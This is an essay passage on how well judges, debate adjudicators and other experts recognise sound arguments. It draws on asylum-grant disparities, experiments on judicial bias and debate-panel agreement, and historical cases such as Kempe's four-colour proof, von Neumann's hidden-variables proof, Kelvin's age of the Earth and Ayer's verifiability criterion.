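If any experts can recognise sound informal arguments, court judges ought to be among them. They hear from both sides, each with a strong reason to look for weaknesses in the other's argument, whereas a referee usually reads a paper without hearing from anyone who wants it rejected. Judges also have years of training and often have to give reasons, and several of them may decide the same case on the same written record.

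Court decisions are still imperfect evidence. A decision can depend on law, on facts (such as whether a witness is lying) or on policy, and the outcome alone doesn't show which. Courts also see an unusual selection of disputes, since people tend to settle or drop those with an obvious answer. Most contested legal questions have no ground truth. When a higher court reverses a lower one, we learn that they disagree, but not which is right. Robert Jackson, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1953 that his own court was infallible only because its decisions were final.

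### Asylum cases

People seeking asylum in the United States have to convince an official, often an immigration judge, that they would face persecution at home for reasons such as their religion or political opinions. Many courts assign these cases at random, so over many cases, judges in the same court should receive similar mixes of strong and weak claims. Large differences in how often they grant asylum must therefore come from the judges.

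*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that the outcome of an asylum claim depended largely on which official decided it. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

These figures set a minimum on how often the two judges would disagree if they heard the same cases. Even if the lenient judge granted every claim that the strict judge granted, they would disagree on 83 of every 100 claims. Assuming that each claim has a right answer, one of them would be wrong about each of those 83, so their average error rate would be at least 41.5%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Most judges were closer together than this extreme pair.

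Differences between cities are harder to interpret. Reason's *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando* reports the study's finding that, from January 2000 to August 2004, judges granted asylum to 54% of applicants in San Francisco, 12% in Atlanta and 40% nationally. Refugees from different countries may settle in different cities, which could explain some of that gap.

The chance of success also varied with the judge's gender and previous career, neither of which affects the strength of a claim. And it varied with whether the applicant had a lawyer, though lawyers may choose stronger cases as well as present them better.

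TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, later obtained case-by-case court records. Its report *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* found that the disparities had grown. TRAC considered whether pressure to clear a backlog was responsible, but the evidence was inconclusive.

Requiring every judge to grant the same share of asylum claims would hide disagreement without removing it, because two judges who each grant 40% of claims can still choose different applicants. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues did not recommend such quotas, and preferred better training and more effective appeals. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, responding to their study, thought people might have to live with some of the inconsistency.

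Asylum judges spend much of their time deciding whether to believe an applicant, often with few documents as evidence. Two judges could often disagree about who is telling the truth and still agree about which legal arguments are sound. The asylum figures therefore probably overstate how much judges disagree about arguments.

### Dissents on appeal

Appeal judges deal mainly with legal argument, and several hear the same appeal. In the US federal courts of appeals, which usually sit in panels of three, a judge dissents in only a few per cent of cases. Chance cannot explain this, because three judges who each upheld nine decisions in ten at random would still split on 27% of appeals.

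However, the judges on a panel confer before they announce a decision, so their votes are not independent. A dissent also takes time to write and may annoy colleagues. Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner, who was an appeals judge, call the resulting reluctance "dissent aversion". Some unanimous decisions will include a judge who disagreed but did not think the point worth a dissent, and many others are unanimous because the appeal was easy.

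At the Supreme Court, by contrast, at least one justice dissents in about half of cases or more. The justices choose nearly all of their cases, often because lower courts have disagreed, so they see few easy ones. They also have a stronger tradition of dissent. Judges with similar training can look almost unanimous or deeply divided, depending on which cases reach them and on their court's customs.

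### Sympathy, politics and the law

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by giving judges the same case and changing one detail. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. The briefs focused on one easily understood legal issue. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether a weak precedent (an earlier decision on a similar question) favoured the defendant, and whether the defendant was a sympathetic figure, which was legally irrelevant.

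Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Only about 16 judges saw each defendant, so that is a difference of roughly seven judges, and the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The precedent was weak, so ignoring it may not have been a mistake, but no legal argument justified treating the defendants differently.

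Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. The judges may not have known what influenced them, or may have known and chosen not to write it down. Either way, someone who read only the reasons would have thought the judges were following the law. A developer who asks expert raters to explain their scores could be misled in the same way.

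*"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports a more reassuring result. The researchers gave 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public problems about the meaning of statutes, to test whether cultural divisions would carry over into legal interpretation. Both groups divided along cultural lines on issues such as climate change and marijuana legalisation, so the judges were not unusually apolitical.

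In one problem, participants decided whether a police officer had broken a disclosure law by alerting a family-counselling centre to a matter. The law was the same in both versions, but some participants read that the centre supported abortion rights and others that it opposed them. Kahan and colleagues found that when the centre supported abortion rights, 52% of "egalitarian individualists" in the public sample (broadly, people who favour equality and personal freedom) and 53% of "hierarchical communitarians" (who favour traditional authority and community) thought the officer had broken the law. When the centre opposed abortion rights, the groups diverged, with 60% of the egalitarian individualists finding a violation.

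Judges' and practising lawyers' answers did not vary with their values in this way, but law students were nearly as biased as the public. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect professional judgement from political bias, but only on questions that call for legal reasoning. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, an earlier experiment by the same group found that ordinary citizens were more likely to see protesters as intimidating when they disliked the protesters' message.

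The two studies of judges tested different influences, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kahan and colleagues tested whether judges with different politics read a statute differently, while Spamann and Klöhn tested whether judges in general treated one defendant better than another. A comparison like Kahan and colleagues' would not detect sympathy that liberal and conservative judges shared, because it would not divide them along political lines. The judges in Kahan and colleagues' study also had less to feel strongly about, since they were given a short problem about a statute rather than a full criminal appeal.

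Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, later gave a similar appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and again found no clear effect of precedent. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought*, had 61 US federal judges spend 50 minutes on a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. The large sympathy effect found in 2016 may therefore depend on the kind of case, or the small sample may have exaggerated it. The weak influence of the law is more consistent across these experiments.

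*Can law students replace judges in experiments of judicial decision making* (2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. The judges' decisions followed sympathy and not the law, while the students followed the law and not sympathy. The design and number of judges closely match those of the 2016 experiment, so this may not be independent confirmation. Students may treat a legal problem as an exam in applying the rule, whereas judges are used to deciding what should happen to somebody. If so, the more experienced group was worse at judging the legal argument alone, at least in this case. In the study by Kahan and colleagues, however, judges were the less biased group. How much experience helps seems to depend on which irrelevant detail might sway the judge.

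### Justice Blackmun's grades

Judges record which side should win, but rarely how good they thought an argument was. But Harry Blackmun, who sat on the Supreme Court from 1970 to 1994, privately graded the lawyers who appeared before him. According to SCOTUSblog, he marked harshly, giving low grades even to two advocates who later became justices.

Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs (2006), in *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court*, tested whether Blackmun's grades for oral arguments predicted the justices' votes. Even after controlling for ideology, they found that a justice was much more likely to vote for a side if Blackmun had graded its lawyer higher than the opposing lawyer. A follow-up paper by the same researchers used a random sample of 539 cases, according to SCOTUSblog's *The Influence of Oral Arguments*.

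One explanation is that good oral argument persuades justices. Another is that a strong case is easier to argue well, since it is hard to answer a hostile question clearly if no good answer exists. The justices also read written briefs before the hearing, which the 2006 study did not control for, so a sound argument in the brief could both win votes and make the lawyer's performance look better.

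Blackmun's opinion of the case may also have affected the grades. Johnson and colleagues argue, in an abstract quoted by Washington Monthly, that the grades plausibly measure quality because they were not simply a product of Blackmun's ideology. But controlling for ideology accounts only for a justice's general leanings, not for Blackmun's view of a particular case after reading the briefs. He might well have found lawyers clearer when they said what he already thought. The grades also depended somewhat on the lawyers' credentials, which are not part of an argument.

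The political scientist Jeffrey Lax raised a related problem in The Monkey Cage's *more on the persuasiveness of oral arguments* (2012). Blackmun would have given a higher grade to an argument that moved him, so his grades partly measure the effect that the researchers wanted to explain. Lax thought this would probably make the researchers underestimate the influence of oral argument.

The grades are therefore an ambiguous measure of soundness, as are theists' and atheists' ratings of arguments about God. Each grade combines the quality of the reasoning, the delivery and the grader's agreement with the conclusion into a single number, so the three can't be separated. Having the same lawyers swap sides and argue the case again would help. The Supreme Court cannot arrange that, but debating competitions do something close to it.

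### Who argued better

In a debating competition, the organisers assign each team a side, so a team may have to defend and attack the same proposal over a tournament. Judges decide which team argued better, not which side is right. *Debatrix* (2024) describes VivesDebate, a collection of 29 debates from a Catalan tournament, all on the same motion. Judges deciding whether the motion was true would have had to give every debate to the same side.

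*General Debate Judge Guide* asks judges to choose the team with the more logical arguments, even if the other team spoke better, which should favour soundness. But it also says that correcting a false argument is the opposing team's job. If that team doesn't answer an argument, or answers it badly, the guide tells judges to treat the argument as valid even if they disagree with it.

The final of the 2025 National Debate Tournament, the US college championship, shows that a verdict can be no guide to whether the proposal under debate is a good idea. A team from the University of Kansas proposed a steep carbon tax on private jets, superyachts and other luxuries. *2025 NDT Alumni News* (National Debate Tournament, 2025) reports that their opponents, from Binghamton University, attacked Kansas's whole approach to debating and asked the judges to impose a luxury tax on the Kansas debate programme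 instead of weighing the merits of the carbon tax. Binghamton won by three votes to two.

Tournaments like this one provide separate votes from several judges on the same arguments, which courts rarely do. The newsletter's results for the two finalists are enough to calculate how often their judges agreed. Each preliminary debate had three judges, and each elimination debate had five, except for one semifinal with nine. Because judges choose between two teams, two judges voting at random would agree 50% of the time.

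| Finalists' debates in 2025 | Debates | Unanimous | Agreement between two judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary rounds | 15 | 11 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Elimination rounds | 8 | 1 | 56% | 0.13 |

In the later rounds, two judges who had heard the same speeches agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. This result comes from only 23 debates, all involving the best teams of one year, so it isn't a general rate. But the contrast with the early rounds fits the evidence from grant reviewers and law students' diagrams. Strong teams meet some much weaker ones early on, and judges can easily tell them apart. The 2019 champions won all 24 of their preliminary votes, according to the National Debate Tournament's *NDT Alumni News*. By the end, the teams are close in ability and the verdict depends more on who is judging.

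Judges sometimes split because they disagree about what a debate is for. The National Debate Tournament's *NDT Book 2020* (2020) describes US college debate in the 2010s as feeling at times like two parallel activities. Some teams argued about policy in the traditional way, while others challenged the assumptions of policy debate or argued from identity politics. Critics also objected to letting teams rank the judges they preferred, which they saw as a way to avoid judges with other perspectives. Such ranking would presumably raise agreement on panels by narrowing the range of people on them.

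### Speaker scores and bias

Many competitions also give each speaker a score. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) contains 256 speeches from 32 debates at prestigious tournaments. In each debate, four teams had 15 minutes to prepare without the internet. The judges, who were told to act as ordinary intelligent voters, ranked the teams and scored each speech between 50 and 100.

The scores averaged 80.25, with a standard deviation of only 2.69. Judges therefore use a small part of the scale, and a gap of five points is large, as may also be true of the Marie Curie grants. Tiwari and colleagues tested three AI models, which came within five points of the official scores only about 70% of the time. If the scores follow a bell curve, giving every speech an 80 would come that close about 94% of the time.

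DebateBench treats the panel's verdict as ground truth and does not report how closely individual judges agreed. Judges in this format normally discuss the debate before settling the results, so the official scores would not show what each judge thought independently. *DEBISS* (2026) has more detailed scores. Five experts with linguistics degrees and debating experience rated the speakers in 16 debates from 1 to 5, with separate marks for argumentation and persuasion.

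Weaver (1977), in *An examination of debater and judge perceptions in debate*, surveyed 380 debaters and 95 judges at seven tournaments and found that the two groups tended to disagree about who had won and how well people had spoken. This is only weak evidence that the judges were unreliable, because debaters have a reason to overrate themselves.

Scott (1954), in *The Objectivity of Debate Judges*, asked 44 college debate coaches which side of a tournament's question they favoured, then compared their answers with the 158 decisions they made as judges. Their opinions had no significant effect on their decisions or their ratings of speakers. This is encouraging, since most of them must have known the subject well, but Scott divided the judges into several small groups, so the study could have missed a moderate bias.

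*The "Dirty Slate"* (2005), a Texas Tech thesis, combined tournament results with a survey and found signs of political bias in the judging of parliamentary debates. Falkenstien's *Rooting for the Home Team* analysed panels at the world university championships and found that judges favoured teams from their own country. Evidently, judges who are told to judge only the arguments do not always do so.

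### What an opponent adds

An opponent has a reason to point out errors like those the *BMJ*'s referees did not report. The judge then has to decide whether an alleged flaw is real, which is often easier than searching a whole argument for flaws.

Opposing advocates may also make judges rely less on their expectations. In a 1972 experiment, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind led some participants to expect a particular verdict, then presented the facts of a case through either two opposing advocates or one neutral investigator. The participants' expectations affected their verdicts less when they heard from two advocates. However, this was a laboratory study, and the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment favoured one defendant despite having briefs from both sides.

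The outcome of a debate also depends on the opponent's skill. An unsound argument can win because the other side ran out of time or missed the flaw, and under the usual rules a judge who notices the flaw is supposed to ignore it. Even good opponents may fail to address each other's arguments. The 2013 National Debate Tournament final also ended 3–2, and one judge complained in a written decision that each team had attacked a caricature of the other's position. The judge largely blamed the split on the teams for leaving the judges to compare the arguments themselves (National Debate Tournament, *2013 final round ballots*, 2013).

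If both lawyers in a case accept a false premise, neither has a reason to challenge it, and a judge who also accepts it will hear nothing to raise doubts. A lawyer who recognises a flaw in the other side's argument may still leave it alone because their own case depends on the same assumption.

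## Celebrated arguments later judged flawed

Referees and judges usually give a verdict within months, and often nobody learns whether it was right, though the answer sometimes emerges over decades. Some arguments that experts admired turned out to contain a mistake, and we can compare the experts' approval of them with what people know now.

A case counts against expert judgement only if it meets three conditions. Experts must have widely accepted the argument. Somebody must later have found a specific flaw in it, since arguments can also go out of fashion without being refuted. And the later verdict must be well supported, because later experts can be wrong too. It also matters how long the flaw went uncorrected, who found it, whether other experts listened, and what settled the question.

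In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. His method sometimes required swapping colours in two chains of regions at once. Each swap was harmless alone, but in 1890 Percy Heawood drew a map on which the two together gave neighbouring regions the same colour. Kempe admitted the mistake. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem with a computer's help in 1976, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof checker verified. Mathematicians had approved a bad proof even in a formal subject, when people were the only checkers. Testing Kempe's conclusion could not have exposed the flaw, because the conclusion was true.

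### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of a measurement result. Two electrons prepared in exactly the same way can give different results. Some physicists hoped to explain this with hidden variables, properties missing from the theory that would fix each result in advance. In a 1932 book, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that nobody could add such variables to quantum mechanics as it stood. Mermin and Schack (2018) reconstruct his argument in *Homer nodded*. In outline, it has six steps.

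1. Every physical quantity, such as position or energy, corresponds to a mathematical object called an operator.
2. The operator for a sum of quantities is the sum of their operators.
3. *(Faulty step)* In any collection of systems, the average of a sum of quantities equals the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure those quantities together.
4. Averages in every collection therefore follow the standard quantum formula, and no collection that follows it gives the same result every time for every quantity.
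5. If hidden variables existed, sorting systems by their hidden values would produce exactly such a collection.
6. So hidden variables cannot exist unless quantum mechanics is false.

The rule about averages is correct for the collections that quantum mechanics describes, but it is a mistake to assume that it also holds in collections sorted by hidden values. Mermin (1993), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, explains this using the spin of a single particle. In suitable units, measuring spin along a direction x, or along y at right angles to it, always gives +1 or −1. Measuring the quantity that corresponds to the sum of these two components requires a different experiment, along the direction halfway between x and y, and always gives about +1.41 or −1.41.

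Suppose physicists prepare many particles so that the sum always comes out as +1.41. The averages along x and y are then 0.71 each, and these add up to about 1.41, as the rule requires. But if each particle has hidden values of +1 or −1 for x and y, those values can only add up to −2, 0 or 2, so the rule fails for every individual particle even though it holds for the average. The rule also fails in a collection sorted by hidden values, because all the particles there have the same values and the average equals the individual value. A hidden-variable theory only has to reproduce the averages after the sorted collections are mixed.

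The philosopher Grete Hermann published this objection in 1935. She wrote that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption" about averages, and that nothing showed the assumption would hold for systems selected by some undiscovered feature. *Grete Hermann* (2008) says scientists almost completely ignored her refutation for nearly thirty years.

*Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks, 2018) examines letters that suggest the neglect was less simple. Hermann had sent an earlier version of her argument to several leading physicists in 1933. Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker read it and took it seriously. Von Weizsäcker replied that December, conceding that the mathematics of quantum mechanics could not by itself rule out a deterministic extension, though he saw strong physical reasons against one. So some of the best-placed experts privately accepted her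 main point within weeks.

Hermann's publications did little to spread her criticism of von Neumann. The full version appeared in a little-known philosophy series, and her four-page summary in a major science journal did not mention him. After long discussions with Heisenberg, she had also come to believe that physicists didn't need hidden variables, so even a physicist who fully agreed with her would have had no reason to do anything differently.

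In 1952 David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory that made the same predictions as quantum mechanics. But in 1963 Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron still described von Neumann's proof as an "early and rather decisive answer". *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (Bub, 2010) quotes this description from the physicist John Bell. Bell made the same criticism of the proof as Hermann, without knowing of hers. His criticism was published in 1966, after lying in a drawer at the journal's offices for more than a year. He later called the proof "not merely false but *foolish*".

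### Whether von Neumann made the mistake

Bub and Dieks think that Bell misread the proof. On their reading, von Neumann used the rule about averages to define the sum of two quantities that nobody can measure together, so the rule is true by definition and cannot be a mistaken assumption. The substantive assumption is that physical quantities correspond to operators, and the proof shows that any hidden-variable theory must break this correspondence.

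Bohm's theory does break it. In one of his examples, a particle sits motionless in a box, yet measuring its momentum gives a large value because the measurement sets the particle moving, so the result is not a property the particle had beforehand. Dieks also points out that von Neumann called it an exaggeration to say that causality was finished, and reportedly accepted Bohm's theory as consistent.

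Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann had already defined these sums another way, by adding the operators. Given that definition, the rule about averages is a claim that can be false. They also note that when von Neumann considered which assumptions would have to fail if hidden variables existed, he named only the ones about operators. He seems to have overlooked the one about averages, which is the easiest to give up.

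The dispute continues. *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited* (2021) sides with Bub and Dieks. In *Hidden Variables* (2024), Golub and Lamoreaux suggest that a mistranslation worsened the dispute. Von Neumann promised to "prüfen" (examine) the possibility of hidden variables, but the English edition has "prove". The mistranslation would not explain Hermann's objection, since Golub and Lamoreaux acknowledge that she probably read the German.

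Both sides agree that the mathematics is correct and does not rule out hidden variables in general, but they disagree about whether von Neumann thought it did. For assessing expert judgement, his intentions matter less than what other physicists believed he had shown, and some certainly believed he had ruled out hidden variables altogether. Louis de Broglie, who had proposed an early hidden-variable theory, admitted in the 1950s that he had overrated the proof's scope. Mermin recalls that professors used the proof to discourage generations of graduate students. But the philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1944 that there was no logically compelling reason to rule out a return to determinism.

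Mermin wonders whether the people who cited the proof had ever studied it. If most had not, the episode mainly shows that experts deferred to a famous name. Raters who have to read each argument without knowing who wrote it would be less likely to make that error. Von Weizsäcker, who conceded the point almost immediately, is better evidence about careful readers.

People can accept a refutation as uncritically as they accept a proof. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) presents the usual story, in which Bell exposed an obvious blunder, as a warning from history. In support, it quotes a summary of the story by Dieks, who was arguing that the story is wrong.

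### Kelvin's age of the Earth

In 1863 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, published a calculation of the Earth's age based on how fast it loses heat. Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter explain the idea in American Scientist (2007) with a hot turkey in a freezer. The skin cools at once, and the cold then spreads inwards, so the rise in temperature with depth beneath the skin becomes less steep over time. Someone who found the turkey could estimate how long it had been there from the steepness of that rise.

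1. The Earth began as a uniformly hot body at about 3,900°C, and its surface has stayed cool since it solidified.
2. *(Faulty step)* Heat travels through the interior only by conduction, as it would through a rigid, uniform solid.
3. The Earth has no undiscovered source of heat.
4. The rise in temperature with depth (the gradient) therefore becomes shallower over time, in proportion to one divided by the square root of the age.
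5. Near the surface, the temperature rises by about 36°C per kilometre.
6. So the Earth solidified roughly 100 million years ago.

The formula behind this is

age = (initial temperature / gradient)² / (π × diffusivity)

where diffusivity measures how quickly temperature changes spread through rock. Dividing 3,900 by 36 gives 108 kilometres. With a diffusivity of about 37 square metres a year, the age comes out at about 100 million years. Because of the square, a gradient half as steep would imply an Earth four times as old. Kelvin allowed for uncertain measurements by giving a range of 24 million to 400 million years.

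The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than eleven times the top of that range. Kelvin's range allowed for measurement errors, but not for the possibility that his model of the Earth was wrong.

According to *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth* (Burchfield, 1975), most geologists had assumed that the Earth's history was practically unlimited, and they took no notice of Kelvin's argument for several years. After Kelvin attacked them openly in 1868, the biologist Thomas Huxley defended them but could not answer the physics. Burchfield thinks Kelvin's influence on late Victorian geology was enormous. Mark Twain joked that "we must yield to him and accept his view" because Kelvin was the highest living authority in science.

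On the other hand, *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (2007) describes geologists as almost unanimously opposed to Kelvin's estimate. Both accounts could be partly right. Late in the nineteenth century, many geologists estimated the Earth's age at close to 100 million years, but Kelvin later cut his figure to about 20 million. Geologists may have accepted that the Earth's age was limited but objected to the lower figure. Kelvin's argument therefore meets the condition of wide acceptance, though less clearly than the popular story suggests.

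### How good evidence made Kelvin more confident

In a second argument, Kelvin calculated that the Sun could have shone at its present rate for no more than 100 million years, because he thought its only plausible source of energy was the gravitational energy released when it formed. In 1895 he quoted the geologist Clarence King's view that agreement between the estimated ages of the Sun and Earth strengthened the physicists' case. But the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had yet discovered, so this calculation was also badly wrong, though for a different reason from the one for the Earth.

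Better measurements also moved Kelvin further from the truth. By 1895, experiments had shown that a typical basalt melts at around 1,200°C, far below the 3,900°C he had assumed. That correction alone would have reduced his estimate to less than 10 million years. King, who also allowed for the effect of pressure on melting, arrived at 24 million, which Kelvin largely accepted. England and colleagues calculate that Kelvin's model gives only 24 million to 96 million years even with today's best values. A reviewer who checked each of Kelvin's numbers could have corrected several without getting any closer to finding the flaw.

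### Perry's critique

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the flaw in 1894. He tried to persuade Kelvin privately, then published his criticism in *Nature* in 1895. Perry wrote that it was hopeless to expect an error in Kelvin's calculation, so he questioned the assumptions. If heat moves more easily deep in the Earth than near the surface, the interior can keep supplying heat to the outer layer, and the temperature gradient near the surface stays steep for much longer than Kelvin thought.

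One way this could happen is convection, in which hot material rises and cooler material sinks. England and colleagues replace the turkey with a bottle of hot cider, whose glass is solid but whose contents circulate. Perry calculated that a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a perfectly convecting interior would fit the measured gradients for an Earth of any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

Kelvin's reply appears in Scientific American as *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*. Perry had considered the possibility that rock conducts heat better when hot, by as much as 75% for each 100°C. Kelvin cited measurements of five kinds of rock. When heated, two hardly changed in conductivity and the other three became less conductive, by 19% to 44% per 100°C. Kelvin also pointed out that Perry had corrected a mathematical mistake, which reduced one of Perry's estimates of the Earth's age from 441 times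 Kelvin's estimate to 131 times.

These were good objections to that version of Perry's argument. But Perry needed only some way for heat to move faster in the deep interior, and the reply did not address convection. On the LMCA rubric, the reply would score well for strength but badly for centrality, because it refutes claims that were not essential to Perry's argument.

Kelvin rejected a fluid interior because the tides showed that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres below the crust were as rigid as steel. Perry answered that material can be rigid over hours and still flow over millions of years, and reminded Kelvin of cobbler's wax. Kelvin himself liked to demonstrate this property by leaving bullets on a layer of wax for months until they sank into it. He still missed Perry's point, and apparently so did nearly everyone else. Some biologists welcomed Perry's conclusion but admitted that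 they couldn't follow the argument. Perry admired Kelvin and did not press the matter for long.

*The Age of the Earth in the Twentieth Century* (2007) recounts how the American geologist T. C. Chamberlin challenged another of Kelvin's assumptions, that the Earth must have begun as a molten ball. Physicists then discovered that radioactive decay releases heat, and in 1904 Ernest Rutherford told an audience, with Kelvin present, that this removed the basis for Kelvin's limit on the Earth's age. Radioactive dating later showed that the Earth is billions of years old.

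Later calculations of convection confirmed that Perry had identified the important mistake in Kelvin's argument. Many scientists still think the mistake was leaving out radioactive heat, but England and colleagues explain why this is wrong. In 100 million years, conduction can draw heat only from about the outer 100 kilometres of the Earth, and the radioactive heat produced in that layer is too small to change Kelvin's answer much.

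So experts learned that Kelvin's conclusion was false and then accepted the wrong explanation of his error for decades. A false conclusion shows that a deductive argument has at least one false premise or invalid step, but not which one. England and colleagues think that geologists might have accepted decades earlier that continents move if they had understood Perry, because the main obstacle was the belief that solid rock cannot flow.

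### Ayer's test for meaningful statements

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the British philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that metaphysics, such as claims about a reality beyond all possible experience, is literally meaningless. The book became one of the best-known philosophy books of the twentieth century. It belonged to logical positivism, a movement that took science and logic as its models of knowledge.

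1. Unless a statement is true or false by definition, it is meaningful only if experience could count for or against it, which makes it verifiable.
2. *(Faulty step)* Metaphysical statements fail this test, given an exact definition of "verifiable".
3. So metaphysical statements are meaningless.

"Verifiable" was hard to define exactly. A definition that required conclusive proof would have excluded scientific laws, which no number of observations can prove. Ayer therefore proposed in 1936 that a statement is verifiable if, together with other premises, it implies something observable that those premises alone don't imply.

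Ayer's criterion turned out to count every sentence as meaningful. "The Absolute is lazy" is the kind of sentence he wanted to exclude. But together with the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white", it implies "this is white", which the premise alone does not. The same construction works for any sentence, as Ayer conceded in his second edition in 1946.

He replaced the definition with a stricter two-part one, which *Logical Positivism and Meaning* sets out. A statement is *directly* verifiable if it reports an observation, or if it implies a new observation when combined only with other observation reports. It is *indirectly* verifiable if, with other premises, it implies something directly verifiable that those premises don't imply alone. The other premises must be true by definition or independently verifiable. This requirement excludes the sentence about the lazy Absolute and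 whiteness, because the added premise would first have to pass the test.

In 1949 the logician Alonzo Church reviewed the second edition for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. The review, Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, is two pages long and disposes of the new definition. Church's method needs three observation reports, none of which implies another. "This is white", "this is round" and "this is warm" will do. From these we can build a compound sentence:

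*Either this is not white but is round, or this is warm and the Absolute is not lazy.*

The compound is directly verifiable. Adding "this is white" rules out the first alternative, so the second must be true and this is warm. "This is white" alone does not imply that this is warm.

Adding "the Absolute is lazy" to the compound instead rules out the second alternative, so the first must be true, and "this is round" follows. Together with a verifiable premise, "the Absolute is lazy" therefore implies an observation, so the sentence is indirectly verifiable.

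The one possible escape is that the compound already implies "this is round" on its own, so that "the Absolute is lazy" adds nothing. But then the compound's second alternative, "the Absolute is not lazy" and "this is warm", must also imply "this is round". Since "this is warm" does not imply that alone, "the Absolute is *not* lazy" is directly verifiable.

For any sentence, either it or its denial therefore passes. Since the denial of a metaphysical statement is also metaphysical, Ayer's definition fails to exclude metaphysics. A reader can confirm this with elementary logic and needs no opinion about the Absolute. The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a simpler problem at about the same time. If "this is white" is verifiable, then so is "this is white and the Absolute is lazy", because the longer sentence also implies that this is white.

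The exchange resembles the Counterexample Game, though Church's objection is unusual in being beyond dispute. It refuted only the 1946 definition, which had been in print for just three years and which many fewer philosophers had endorsed than accepted Ayer's general idea. Philosophers went on proposing better definitions, and they also disagreed about what the test should apply to. As *Verifiability Principle* explains, sentences can be meaningful but are not properly true or false, so it is odd to call them verifiable, while statements can be true or false but are not usually called meaningful.

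Of the three cases, Ayer's therefore has the least evidence that the argument was widely accepted and the most that it was later judged flawed. It also shows that a claim is much easier to criticise when its author states it exactly. While "verifiable" stayed vague, a defender could answer each objection by saying that the critic had misunderstood the word.

### Quine and Jackson

Philosophers often disagree about whether anyone has found a flaw in a celebrated argument. W. V. Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) attacks the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic statements, whose truth depends on how the world is ("some bachelors are tall"). Quine argued that every attempt to explain analyticity relies on ideas that are just as unclear, such as two words having the same meaning. He also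 argued that experience tests our beliefs as a group, so we could keep or give up any belief if we changed enough of the others.

Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" is among the most admired papers in twentieth-century philosophy. It attacks the analytic–synthetic distinction, yet in the 2020 PhilPapers survey about 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards that distinction, and 26% rejected or leaned against it. The 2009 figures were similar, at 65% and 27%.

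Paul Grice and Peter Strawson replied in 1956 that an idea can be usable even if nobody can give it a non-circular definition. People who learn the distinction from a few examples largely agree about new ones, which would be surprising if there were no distinction to learn. A follower of Quine can answer that people might be agreeing about something else, such as which statements seem obvious. Philosophers still haven't settled this, so Quine's paper doesn't meet the condition that the later verdict be well supported. Some of the 62% may also accept a more modest distinction than the one Quine attacked.

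Gary Gutting used "Two Dogmas" as a case study in *What Philosophers Know* (2009). He argued that the celebrated works of recent philosophy rarely contain the decisive arguments that philosophers credit them with. In his view, much of the paper's influence came from Quine's attractive alternative picture of knowledge rather than from a conclusive refutation. He still thinks philosophers have learned a good deal, for example about which distinctions matter and which ways of developing a theory work better than others.

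If Gutting is right, experts can rate an argument highly for valuable qualities other than soundness. A paper can open up a subject, or make a neglected position look worth defending, without establishing its conclusion. Those are good reasons to publish and teach the paper, but a developer would be wrong to treat philosophers' admiration for Quine's argument as a judgment that his premises are true.

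Frank Jackson's knowledge argument, from 1982, concerns a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen red. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she already knew all the physical facts, what she learns must be a non-physical fact, and physicalism is false.

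David Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities, such as imagining and recognising red, but learns no new fact. Other critics say she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Jackson himself had given up the argument by the late 1990s, but others, including David Chalmers, still defend versions of it.

How much weight Jackson's change of mind deserves depends on his reasons. He had originally accepted that the non-physical side of experience has no effect on the physical world. But then what Mary learns cannot make her exclaim at the tomato, which is awkward for an argument based on her surprise. Jackson came to think that science left no room for properties with no physical effects, and concluded that the argument must go wrong somewhere. He then used an account of how experiences represent the world to look for the mistake.

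Rejecting an argument because of its conclusion can be reasonable, as with the proof that 1 equals 2. But because Jackson's change of mind depended on his view of the conclusion, it is not independent evidence of a flaw in the reasoning, though it does show that one very well-informed reader would have rated the same argument differently in 1982 and 2002. Quine's and Jackson's arguments would presumably fail van Inwagen's test, but according to van Inwagen, so would any other substantive philosophical argument.

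### Arguments missing from the record

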